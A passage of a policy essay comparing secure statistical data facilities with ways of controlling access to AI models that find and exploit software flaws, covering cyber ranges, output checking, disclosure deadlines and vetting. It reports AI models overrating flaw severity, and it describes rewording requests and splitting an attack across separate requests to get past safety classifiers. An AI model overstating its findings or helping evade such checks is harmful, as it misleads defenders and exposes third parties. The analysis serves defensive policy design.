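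Zero Energy also had a set-up error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. This made the test easier than AISI intended, but it gave the models no way to attack real targets because the range had no internet connection. Range builders will keep making mistakes, and a good enclosure limits the harm those mistakes can cause.

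The main drawback of a controlled environment is that it is less realistic than a working network. Zero Energy has no real users, no cloud login service and none of the forgotten old machines found on most companies' networks. AISI had to turn off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. A hospital that copied its network into a range would probably leave out the forgotten server that an intruder would use. Some clients also can't legally hand over their code or patient systems for copying.

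The right place therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Best place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software | Provider's range | Anyone can copy the code in, and the exploit can stay inside |
| Proving that a known flaw is serious | Provider's range, if the software will run there | A copy is enough for the proof |
| Training testers, or trying out a new model | Provider's range | Mistakes harm nobody |
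| Reviewing a company's private code | Isolated machine at the company | The code is secret, and the work doesn't need the live network |
| Responding to an intrusion | Victim's own isolated copy of the logs | The logs are sensitive and the work is urgent |
| Penetration testing of a real network | Client's network, with a fixed list of reachable targets | The network's own quirks are what the client is paying to have tested |

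OpenAI already advises customers to work in controlled environments without access to sensitive live systems or the open internet, and to test the boundaries of those environments regularly. This advice suits every row in the table except the last, a live penetration test. The best available substitute there is to limit the connections, have a person approve risky steps and keep someone ready to stop the agent.

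A provider-run range could also serve independent researchers, as a safe room serves an economist without a university agreement. The provider would supply the locked-down computer, network limits and monitoring that it would otherwise expect from an employer. The researcher could then develop an exploit for a copy of the Linux kernel but couldn't run it against anyone else's machine. Anthropic and OpenAI don't list such a range among the terms of their access programmes. Building one would cost money, and it would protect third parties only if the exploit stayed inside or went straight to the people who can fix the flaw.

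## Can the results of exploit work be checked before release?

If a provider ran a range, someone would have to decide what may leave it. In a secure research environment, output checkers make this decision. They look for disclosure, which the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data.

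### How a table can give a firm away

Suppose the labour economist wants to publish the turnover of three industries in one town. In this made-up table, the last two columns show what readers would see after each of two rounds of checking:

| Industry | Firms | True turnover | One figure hidden | Two figures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | 40 | £9.0m | £9.0m | £9.0m |
| Brewers | 25 | £6.0m | £6.0m | Hidden |
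| Distillers | 2 | £1.0m | Hidden | Hidden |
| Total | 67 | £16.0m | £16.0m | £16.0m |

The town has only two distillers. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) explains the danger using a similar pair of companies. One knows its own turnover was £400,000, so it can subtract this from the published total of £1 million to find that its rival's was £600,000. If there were a third company, the first could work out only the combined turnover of the other two. Three is therefore the lowest count that gives any protection. Facilities often set a higher minimum because people can combine one result with others. Suppose this facility requires ten.

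The distillers fail that test, so the checker hides their figure, a step statisticians call primary suppression. But a reader can recover it from the rest of the table: 16.0 − 9.0 − 6.0 = 1.0. The checker therefore has to hide the brewers' figure too, even though a figure covering 25 brewers would be safe on its own. The reader can then tell only that brewers and distillers earned £7 million between them. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* calls this secondary suppression and advises choosing the extra figures so that the table loses as little information as possible. Choosing them is a hard mathematical problem in larger tables. *An Improved Formulation of the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression* gives examples in which the usual tests of a table's safety don't work properly.

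The total for the 40 bakers could still be unsafe to release. Suppose the largest baker has a turnover of £8.1 million, the second largest £0.5 million, and the other 38 share £0.4 million. The second largest can subtract its own turnover from the £9 million total and get £8.5 million, which is only about 5% more than the largest baker's turnover.

Agencies use dominance rules to catch this. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* describes two that Ireland's statistics office uses. Under the (n, k) rule, a figure fails if the n largest firms account for more than k% of it. With n = 1 and k = 75, the bakers' total fails because one firm accounts for 90%. Under the p% rule, a figure fails if one firm could use it to estimate another's value to within p%. With p = 10, the bakers' total also fails this rule.

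### Rules, judgement and staff time

A facility can apply these tests through rules-based checking, where the minimum of ten is a hard limit, or principles-based checking, where it is the default and the researcher can argue for an exception. In *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, Ritchie (2022) describes the minimum as the starting point for a conversation about what is acceptable.

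Small numbers aren't always harmful. Griffiths and colleagues describe how the Department of Health refused to publish figures on late abortions because some counts were in single digits and it feared that people could identify the women. A strict minimum count would also have blocked the figures, but in 2011 the High Court ruled that the department should publish them because, as statistics, they were no longer personal data.

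Rules can also let dangerous results through. Suppose the economist publishes the total turnover of all 40 bakers, and a month later the total for the 39 with fewer than 250 staff. Both tables meet a minimum of ten firms, but subtracting one total from the other gives the turnover of the single large firm. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes this kind of attack, called differencing, as a weakness of existing rules-based tools. A person who remembers the first table is more likely to notice the problem.

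Judging whether a result is safe to release takes skilled staff. DARE UK's *SACRO* says that two experts typically check each result, which is expensive and can create a bottleneck for researchers. OpenSAFELY also has two trained people check everything independently, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*.

SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is meant to reduce this work. Researchers write their analysis in the usual way, and a tool called ACRO tests each result as they produce it and classes it as safe, in need of more analysis, or too risky to publish. The researcher can choose a remedy, such as merging the distillers with the brewers, but a human checker still has to approve the result.

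Data services have begun trying SACRO on real work. Elizabeth Green, who works on it at the University of the West of England, reports that it didn't run on some older statistical software. It also failed to recognise a well-established command that prepares the data and fits a model in one step, so researchers had to do each separately. Such problems are ordinary for new software, but they show that an automatic checker can check only the kinds of analysis its designers planned for. Green doesn't say how much time SACRO saves, and her team is still asking researchers about their waiting times.

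### When the danger is the proof

Output checking works well for the economist because her finding doesn't depend on revealing anyone's details. Her main result might be a regression estimate of how young workers' hours change when the minimum wage rises. An estimate based on thousands of people usually reveals nothing about any one of them, and checking it doesn't make it less useful.

An exploit is both useful to a defender and dangerous because it works. Suppose a tester has written an exploit that gets into a hospital's patient database. If a checker deleted the step that gets past the login, the exploit would be harmless, but it would no longer prove that the database is vulnerable. Software makers often want that proof. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty rules require a working proof of concept and allow the company to close theoretical reports written by AI.

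Testers can partly solve this by making the exploit do something harmless once it gets in, such as opening the calculator. This protects the hospital from accidents during the demonstration but does little if someone steals the file, because getting in is the hard part and the thief can make the exploit run his own program instead of the calculator.

A checker would also have no obvious number to use as a minimum. The closest is probably the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends for deciding what to patch first. It estimates the probability that attackers will use a given vulnerability within 30 days. But it scores only vulnerabilities already in the public catalogue, so it can't help a checker with an unpublished one.

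### What a checker could decide about each output

Security work produces several kinds of output, and a checker could do more with some than with others:

| Output | Example | What a checker can establish | What the file doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A description of a flaw in a program | Whether the flaw is real and how serious it is | Whether the reader will fix it or exploit it |
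| Proof of concept | A file that makes the program crash | Whether it triggers the flaw | How soon someone could turn it into an attack |
| Full exploit | Code that takes control of a machine | Whether it works, and on which versions | Whether the target's owner has agreed |
| Patch | Corrected code | Whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything | How many people will install it before attackers study it |

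Checking findings for accuracy already works fairly well. Anthropic has six outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws its models report in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. The models' severity ratings are less reliable. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

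Even when a finding is accurate, someone still has to decide who should receive it, because a true report about an unpatched program may show attackers where to look. A false report wastes a volunteer's time but doesn't help attackers.

The line between a proof of concept and a full exploit isn't sharp either. OpenAI describes a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers. An undefined value could become an enormous number, and a program that used this number to look up an item in a list could read or overwrite memory far beyond the list's end. This flaw alone didn't let an attacker escape the engine's sandbox, which is meant to contain such damage, but GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw that did. Chrome has another sandbox around the engine, so the two flaws together still weren't enough for a complete takeover.

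A checker could release a demonstration of the first flaw and hold back the combination of the two flaws. That would be sensible for a public blog post but would make little sense for the report to Google, whose engineers needed to know about both flaws to fix them. OpenAI reported its findings to Google privately, and Google fixed the first flaw.

Some full exploits are so dangerous that it is easy to decide to hold them back. Claude Mythos Preview built one against wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The library's developers had already fixed the flaw when Anthropic announced this in May, but Anthropic still held back its full technical analysis for a few weeks.

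Attackers can study a patch to build an exploit, even though a patch looks like the safest output. Anthropic's guidance to security teams says that AI models excel at this, which leaves users less time to install the patch. A checker can't solve this by withholding the patch, because then nobody could fix their software. Staff can at least test that the patch works and arrange for as many users as possible to get it at once.

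### Safeguard classifiers as output checkers

AI companies already check outputs automatically with safeguard classifiers. A classifier works immediately and doesn't need a team of experts, whereas an economist has to wait for two people to read her tables.

The safeguards on Anthropic's public models work like strict rules-based checking, with no one to discuss an exception with. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company calls them conservative, says they block most cyber work, and acknowledges that it is still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

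Verification changes which rules apply, but it doesn't show who owns the target. A checker at a data facility knows which project the economist is working on and can look up what she has already published. A classifier has only the text, which may not show whether a server belongs to the tester's client or to a stranger. A register of permitted targets would help, as it would with monitoring, unless the exploit names no target.

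Differencing has a close equivalent here. A user could ask for help with a memory flaw on Monday and a sandbox escape on Thursday, then combine the results on his own computer. Each answer might look like ordinary research, and only someone who compared the two would see that together they make an attack.

The economist can also ask the checker why an output was refused and agree on a safer version. A tester whose request triggers the classifier will usually try different wording, but attackers do the same to get past it, so the provider has to guess whether it is dealing with a tester or an attacker.

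### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers control outputs through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw immediately gives the software's maker the full details in private, and agrees to publish only after a set time or a fix. This suits exploits better than statistical output checking does, because it controls who gets the dangerous information and when, without requiring anyone to make it harmless.

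The usual deadline has been 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Anthropic's target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch is out |
| Any other flaw | Publish after 45 days, or when a patch is out |
| Maintainer is making progress near the deadline | Up to 14 more days on request |
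| Attackers already using the flaw | Seven days, with seven more on request |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after the patch |

If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes. Its policy says a person has generally confirmed a finding before Anthropic reports it. By 2 November 2026, though, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

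Short deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But they are hard on the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down by May. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is well within a 30-day limit, but that average presumably left out the flaws still waiting for a patch, so the true average is probably longer.

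By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, about 12%. Some reports were recent, others may have been false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, many of these flaws could easily stay unpatched for more than 45 days. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports, and this may help them more than any particular deadline.

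The main weakness of coordinated disclosure is that nobody can stop a researcher from publishing early or selling the flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy applies to flaws that Anthropic finds itself, so it doesn't bind a customer who finds one with Claude.

Even a company that follows the practice can miss its deadlines. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of its disclosures, VulnCheck, a security vendor, complained that ten findings were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline. It counted another 168 that would reach the deadline within 30 days. VulnCheck could do this because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the original. The ledger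 had 7,349 entries by November. It can't fully prove when Anthropic found a flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the company listed the hash.

A provider could ask its customers to keep similar ledgers, which would make it easier to notice a firm that had known about a serious flaw for months without disclosing it. But a firm that wanted to hide an exploit would leave it out of the ledger.

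### How Glasswing relaxed its terms

Too much control over findings also causes harm, because a flaw in shared software may affect thousands of organisations besides the one that found it. Project Glasswing ran into this problem in its first weeks. Anthropic had promised at the launch to share what it learned with the whole industry, but according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026), confidentiality terms in the partners' agreements barred them from sharing what they found.

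In May 2026 Anthropic told partners they could generally disclose their part in the project and share findings, best practices, tools or code at their own discretion. A spokesperson quoted by teiss said "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections at the outset. The spokesperson disputed only part of the criticism, since a confidentiality clause restricts sharing even if the document containing it is not called an NDA. Another statement, which Tech Brew cites from the Wall Street Journal, said Anthropic had changed the terms as the programme matured so that partners could share key information broadly.

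Project Glasswing partners may now share Mythos findings outside the programme with other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web. Quartz (2026) adds that partners should follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

Statistical agencies don't let researchers decide what is safe to take out, but Anthropic gave its partners this discretion. That was reasonable for findings, because a bank that discovers a flaw in common software should be able to warn other banks without waiting for Anthropic to read its report. The permission to share "tools or code" deserves more caution, because code could include a working exploit. A large company's security team will probably handle an exploit responsibly, but the team that receives it may be less careful, and Anthropic has never vetted that team.

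### Reviewing only what leaves

Checking every security output by hand would take hundreds of people. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 flaws over about four months. If two experts each spent an hour on every flaw, checking them all would take 258,000 hours. At 1,650 hours a year, one full-time checker works about 550 hours in four months, so a provider would need roughly 470 checkers.

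Human review is already delaying Anthropic's disclosures. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that the maintainers wouldn't need to fix. Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and its partners lacked the capacity to report them. Maintainers may not know about a real flaw while it waits to be reported.

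Most security outputs don't need this kind of review. The 129,000 flaws were in the partners' own systems, so a partner could often fix one without sending anything to anyone else. A provider could require review only when somebody wants to publish an exploit or pass it to another organisation. The check could then depend on who would receive it:

| Recipient | Suitable check | Should the recipient have to wait? |
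|---|---|---|
| The team testing its own system | None beyond the usual monitoring | No |
| The software's maker | Confirm that the address really belongs to the maker | No |
| A client who ordered the test | Confirm that the contract covers the system | No |
| Other defenders who use the software | A second person asks whether a description or a detection rule would be enough | Briefly |
| The public | A reviewer considers whether a patch exists, how many people have installed it, and whether readers need working code | Until most users have had time to patch |

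The delay would matter most for reports to the software's maker. If a patch takes 14 days to write and a review adds five days before the maker hears of the flaw, users stay exposed more than a third longer. If attackers are already using the flaw and the target is seven days, the maker would have only two left.

A review before publication would not usually delay it. Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, and a five-day review would fit within that period. Defenders would already have the patch and could learn that it was urgent. If an attack is in progress, however, exact details may help other organisations recognise it. Anthropic allows itself to publish sooner in that case, and a reviewer should be able to allow earlier publication too.

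Software makers could also choose how much checking they want before a report reaches them. While Anthropic was confirming its first flaw in the Firefox browser, Claude found 50 more inputs that made the browser crash. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without confirming each one. A volunteer who maintains a project alone would probably prefer a few carefully checked reports a month. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that sign up, so those projects have at least agreed to receive the results.

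The hardest part is making sure customers submit exploits for review. An exploit from a hosted model is already on the tester's computer, and the provider can't see whether she emails it to someone. A review rule would still help honest testers, because a second person might notice that a blog post included too much code or that an email was going to the wrong address. But a criminal who lied to get access wouldn't ask for a review. To stop him, the provider would have to keep the exploit inside a range, where a checker could refuse to release it.

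## Who should decide on access, and how are breaches punished?

Since a criminal won't submit his exploits for review, an AI provider has to keep him out or deter him with the threat of punishment. Statistical agencies do both under laws that also restrict the agencies themselves, while AI companies rely mainly on contracts they write.

### Limits on the British accreditor

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish its conditions for accreditation and its grounds for withdrawing it. The Authority must consult the privacy regulator and several other bodies before changing either, and Parliament must approve its code of practice. A rejected applicant can therefore check the decision against rules that existed before they applied.

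The Act also lets the Authority delegate accreditation to anyone who is "fit and proper" and has expertise in statistical research. A public body can therefore stay responsible for the scheme while specialists do the daily work.

The UK Statistics Authority says the Research Accreditation Panel must have an independent chair and at least six other independent members. The panel also includes at least three people from government bodies that supply data and one who represents the National Statistician. At those minimum numbers, independent members, including the chair, hold seven of the 11 seats. Members must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, stay out of decisions that could involve a conflict.

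Outsiders can follow much of this process. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list the accredited researchers and projects, and the Panel has committed to publishing its minutes and its reasons for rejecting applications. A journalist who wonders why a retailer has access to earnings records can look up the project. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* (2018) asks producers of statistics to publish their safeguards so that others can scrutinise them.

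The appeals process is weaker. The economist has 28 working days to appeal against a decision by the Panel, but she can only argue that it didn't follow its own procedures or that there was some other irregularity, not that her study was good. The Panel's chair, another Panel member and the chair of an ethics committee hear the appeal, so two of the three come from the body that made the decision. They can take up to 15 working days after the appeal deadline to meet, and she may wait another 15 for their decision. A security firm with clients waiting would need a faster process.

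### From retraining to prison

Most penalties for misusing data never involve a court. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) starts with retraining and moves up through suspensions of four, six and 12 months to a permanent ban. For serious breaches it punishes the researcher's institution too, as these examples show:

| Breach | Researcher | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the secure environment's security rules | Temporary or permanent suspension; up to five years without research council funding | One year's suspension; one year without funding |
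| Trying to identify someone in the data | Permanent suspension; permanent loss of funding | One year's suspension; five years without funding |
| Sharing the most sensitive data with unauthorised people | Permanent suspension; permanent loss of funding | Five years' suspension; five years without funding |

The funding comes from the Economic and Social Research Council, a major public funder of British social science. If the economist emailed a confidential file to a friend, her university could lose access to data and grants for five years. This gives the university a strong reason to supervise her, but it also punishes hundreds of colleagues who did nothing wrong and may tempt a head of department to keep quiet about a breach.

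To counter that temptation, the UK Data Service may impose a lighter penalty on someone who reports an accident promptly, and it treats failure to report as a breach in itself. Universities can add their own rules. Under the University of Surrey's *Security Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024), a researcher who doesn't report a suspected breach within 24 hours gets a six-month ban, which can become permanent.

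A researcher can also appeal against a UK Data Service penalty because the facts are wrong or the punishment is disproportionate, which are broader grounds than the Panel's appeal allows. But the director who hears the UK Data Service appeal may increase the penalty.

The criminal law covers disclosure of information that identifies someone:

| Law | Who commits the offence | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
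|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Digital Economy Act 2017, section 66 | Someone who discloses identifying information, knowing that it is forbidden or being reckless about it | Two years | No fixed limit |
| UK: Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, section 39 | Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information held by the Authority | Two years | No fixed limit |
| US: Title 13, section 214 | A sworn employee or researcher who discloses protected census information | Five years | $5,000 in the section itself; $250,000 under general sentencing law |
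| US: Title 44, section 3572 | A sworn officer, employee or agent who wilfully discloses information collected for statistics under a promise of confidentiality | Five years | $250,000 |

The British figures are for the most serious cases, which go before a jury. Lower courts can impose shorter sentences. The rule for tax records is stricter. Disclosing them is an offence unless the accused can prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The second American offence is part of the confidentiality rules in Title 44 of the U.S. Code (2024), which protect data across the federal statistical agencies.

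The UK Data Service warns its users that ONS has promised to seek prosecution under the 2007 Act for any disclosure, unless the researcher made it by accident and reported it, or clearly had a reasonable belief that it was allowed. The Service designs its compulsory training to rule out the second exception, so completing the course is also evidence that a researcher knew the rules.

The policy doesn't give any example of a prosecution, and the maximum sentence is only what a court could impose. The threat may still deter people, especially those with a career to lose.

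The evidence that organisations use bans is better. After the marketplace listings in April, UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirmed that the charity had banned the investigators and institutions involved. DW reports that the charity also referred itself to Britain's privacy regulator. A British court would have had trouble reaching the people who exported the data, because they were at Chinese hospitals, but UK Biobank could close their accounts from Britain.

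ONS largely avoids this problem by forbidding access from abroad. AI companies have customers in many countries, so they will often face the same problem as UK Biobank.

### What the contracts allow

Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers commits a crime, regardless of what their access contract allows. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets a maximum of two years in prison for unauthorised access and ten for deliberately impairing a computer. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI for such attacks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

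Until an attack takes place, the law punishes sharing access to an AI security tool less severely than sharing confidential data. An economist who gives identifiable records to a friend can go to prison even if the friend never opens the file. But a penetration tester who lends a colleague her login to a model that can develop exploits has mainly broken a contract, and the likely punishment is that she or her employer loses access.

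Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is slightly better for customers than the October wording, which set no condition, but Anthropic still decides whether a violation has happened. OpenAI's August terms allowed it to take any action it thought necessary to protect its services "or its business", including cutting off a customer without a refund. The phrase "or its business" could cover a purely commercial dispute.

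A provider needs some discretion to cut off access. If a model is attacking a bank through a customer's account, the provider should stop it within minutes, even though the customer may turn out to be innocent. But a permanent ban doesn't need to be imposed that quickly. The provider could suspend the account at once, then explain the evidence to the customer and let someone else review the case.

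Neither company's published terms include an independent appeal. Anthropic lets a firm reapply after seven days, which helps if the firm sent the wrong certificate, but not if it met the published conditions and doesn't know why it was rejected.

In October, Anthropic gave some general reasons for refusing applicants. It was cautious about compelled access and about military, intelligence or police customers. It also considered whether an organisation's main business was defensive, whether Anthropic could verify the organisation, and whether somebody might divert the model's capabilities. These concerns are sensible, but some are hard for an applicant to fix, because a firm can't change its country's laws. By early December Anthropic had removed the list from its help page, so new applicants learn less about why it might refuse them.

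The companies could be more open without copying the British registers exactly. A list of accredited economists is of little use to a thief, but criminals could use a list of everyone with Red Team Access to choose whose login to steal. A provider could instead publish the number of applications, approvals and bans in each country, with summaries of the reasons for its decisions. An outside auditor could check the full list in private.

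### Providers that compete with their applicants

A statistical agency has no commercial reason to refuse data to an economist studying the minimum wage, because it doesn't sell such studies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products, and some of the firms that apply to them for access sell similar ones, so the two companies may have a commercial reason to refuse those firms.

AI companies have a conflict of interest when they decide on access for firms they compete with. A start-up that wants to build a code scanner on Claude has to tell Anthropic what the scanner does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, but Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security. Anthropic might delay the start-up or learn from its plans, and even if nobody there would do so, the start-up can't check. OpenAI has the same conflict with the testing firms it approves, because its Daybreak Red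 Team product does some of the same work.

Providers also have a financial incentive to approve applicants, because each approved customer may buy more of the model. This gives a provider a reason to approve a large bank even if its security team is badly run. Together, the two incentives favour big customers over small competitors, whichever is safer.

A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping its reviewers separate from its sales and product teams and forbidding the reviewers to share what applicants submit. The British Panel's rule that members with a conflict step aside wouldn't work here, because the whole company has the conflict.

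OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company shouldn't be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). She was explaining why OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies, and she said it would take some guidance from the White House. But four months later, OpenAI's terms still gave it sole discretion to suspend those bodies.

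### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't say which agencies take part, what they check or whether they can veto an applicant. Government reviewers could help, since they may know that an apparently ordinary company works for a foreign intelligence service. But to get the strongest tools, a French firm that tests power grids may have to let the US government learn which critical systems it tests and what it can't yet do.

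The June executive order gives the government a wider role in releasing new models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers of covered models will then work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get access before the public, as California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* explains.

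The arrangement is voluntary, and the White House stresses that the order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that federal leverage could still make the arrangement an industry standard in practice. If so, its secrecy would matter more. The government has a good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on it. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the government could publish as the British authority publishes its own.

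Contracts also give a company little power over a government customer. In August, OpenAI's extra terms for government users allowed only defensive work. If an intelligence agency secretly broke that rule, OpenAI might not find out. Even if it did, it might hesitate to cut off an agency that regulates it or buys from it.

### Europe's compulsory access for vetted researchers

The European Union has a scheme in which a public authority chooses the researchers and a company then has to serve them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to request internal data that might show, for example, whether a video app recommends content about self-harm to teenagers. The app's owner has an obvious motive to refuse, so the law gives the decision to national regulators called Digital Services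 Coordinators. The process works like this:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, or to the regulator in her own country, which gives a first opinion. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether she and her project qualify.
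3. If they do, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose an alternative.
5. The regulator has another 15 days to decide on the platform's objection.

If the researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end her access after hearing her side. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

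The European Commission set out the details in a delegated act that came into force on 29 October 2025. The act gives the regulator 80 working days to decide on an application, so even one sent on the first day might not have received an answer until late February 2026. A few months of use is too little to show whether vetted researchers keep the data safe.

The Commission has shown that it will punish platforms for obstructing researchers. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. But access to public data falls under a separate rule that doesn't involve vetting by a regulator, so the fine doesn't show how well the new procedure works.

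An AI version of the European scheme might let a national cybersecurity agency vet a hospital's security team and then order an AI provider to give the team access. This would help a start-up whose product competes with the provider's, or a researcher who wants to test the provider's own safeguards. Most defenders need it less, because AI companies already want to sell to them. The European scheme also requires independence from commercial interests, which excludes many people who do security work, such as those at testing firms.

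Forcing providers to grant access would be riskier for exploits than for data about recommendations. If a regulator made a provider serve someone it distrusted, and that person attacked a hospital, the regulator and the provider could each blame the other. The law would at least have to let the provider keep monitoring such users and suspend them immediately. It should also excuse the provider from liability for the decision to admit them, but not for ignoring later warnings.

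### Company, accreditor or government?

Somebody other than the provider could vet security workers without forcing the provider to accept them. The choice involves several trade-offs:

| | Company decides | Independent accreditor | Government licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Understands the model and sees how people use it | Can specialise in checking people and firms | Can use police and intelligence records |
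| Speed | Days for basic access | Days, if it has enough staff | Probably weeks or months |
| Fairness across borders | Depends on company policy and its home government | Could use the same criteria everywhere | Likely to favour its own firms and allies |
| Main risk of capture | The company's own sales and products | The people who pay its fees | Agencies with their own use for exploits |
| Liability for a bad decision | Rests with one company | Needs dividing by contract | Victims may find it hard to sue the state |

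The provider's best argument for deciding on access is that it can see what customers do. An accreditor can check a tester's references before she gets access, but only the provider can see if she later asks the tool for ransomware. Any good arrangement therefore leaves monitoring and emergency suspension with the provider.

Checking whether a person or firm is trustworthy doesn't require knowledge of how Claude works, and an independent accreditor that did thousands of checks would probably get better at spotting front companies. It could also refuse a large customer without losing a sale. The British Panel averaged under two working days per application in 2025, so independent reviewers can be quick once they receive the paperwork.

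Governments have better information about spies and serious criminals, but also the most troubling conflict of interest. The NSA, which helps set the American threshold for covered models, both defends computer systems and gathers foreign intelligence. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might want some flaws to stay unfixed, or want to keep the tools for finding them from researchers in certain countries. Other governments would face similar temptations. If every country issued its own licence, a firm with clients in ten countries might need ten licences.

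Governments can still run a narrower scheme well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves testing firms under a scheme called CHECK, mainly so that public bodies know whom to hire. Anthropic already accepts CHECK status as evidence for Red Team Access. This lets a testing firm show Anthropic that the British government has examined it, but the government does not decide who may use Claude.

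An independent accreditor seems best placed to judge most security workers' identity, competence and past conduct, and the provider to decide what its own model may do for them. Government review is easier to justify for the small group that tests power grids and payment networks, where a mistake could endanger a whole country. That review would be fairer if the applicant's own government took part alongside the American one.

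### One accreditation for several companies

A testing firm that wants to use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently needs separate approval from each company. Even within Anthropic, approval for one of a firm's accounts doesn't carry over to another.

British data facilities already share an accreditation, so the economist can use hers at both ONS and the UK Data Service's secure environment. Under the UK Statistics Authority's draft rules, accredited facilities could also learn which researchers the Authority had suspended. A person banned at one facility for lending out a login would then find it harder to start again at another.

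Sharing changes the effect of mistakes. Suppose any vetting process, separate or shared, has a 5% chance of admitting a given attacker and a 5% chance of refusing a given honest applicant. If three companies make independent decisions, and each applicant tries all three, the results compare like this:

| Outcome | Three separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into at least one company | 14.3% | 5% |
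| Attacker gets into all three | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Honest applicant can't get into any | 0.0125% | 5% |

An attacker may need only one exploit-capable model, so the first row probably matters most for hospitals, and it favours a shared accreditor. Real checks aren't fully independent, because a convincing fake company could fool all three reviewers. This would reduce the shared accreditor's advantage, unless it used the money saved on duplicate checks to investigate each applicant more thoroughly.

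The last row shows the drawback. A tester whom Anthropic wrongly refuses today can still try OpenAI, but a refusal under a shared scheme could end her career. She would need to be able to see the main reasons, answer the evidence against her and appeal to people who hadn't made the original decision. The appeal should cover whether the decision was right as well as whether the accreditor followed its procedures.

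Competition law is another reason to make the accreditor independent. If rival companies privately agreed which security firms to refuse, the refused firms could accuse them of a boycott. Published criteria and a separate decision-maker would make that accusation harder to sustain. Each company should also be able to admit applicants without accreditation, perhaps with tighter limits, so that a mistaken refusal by the accreditor wouldn't shut them out of every company's tools.

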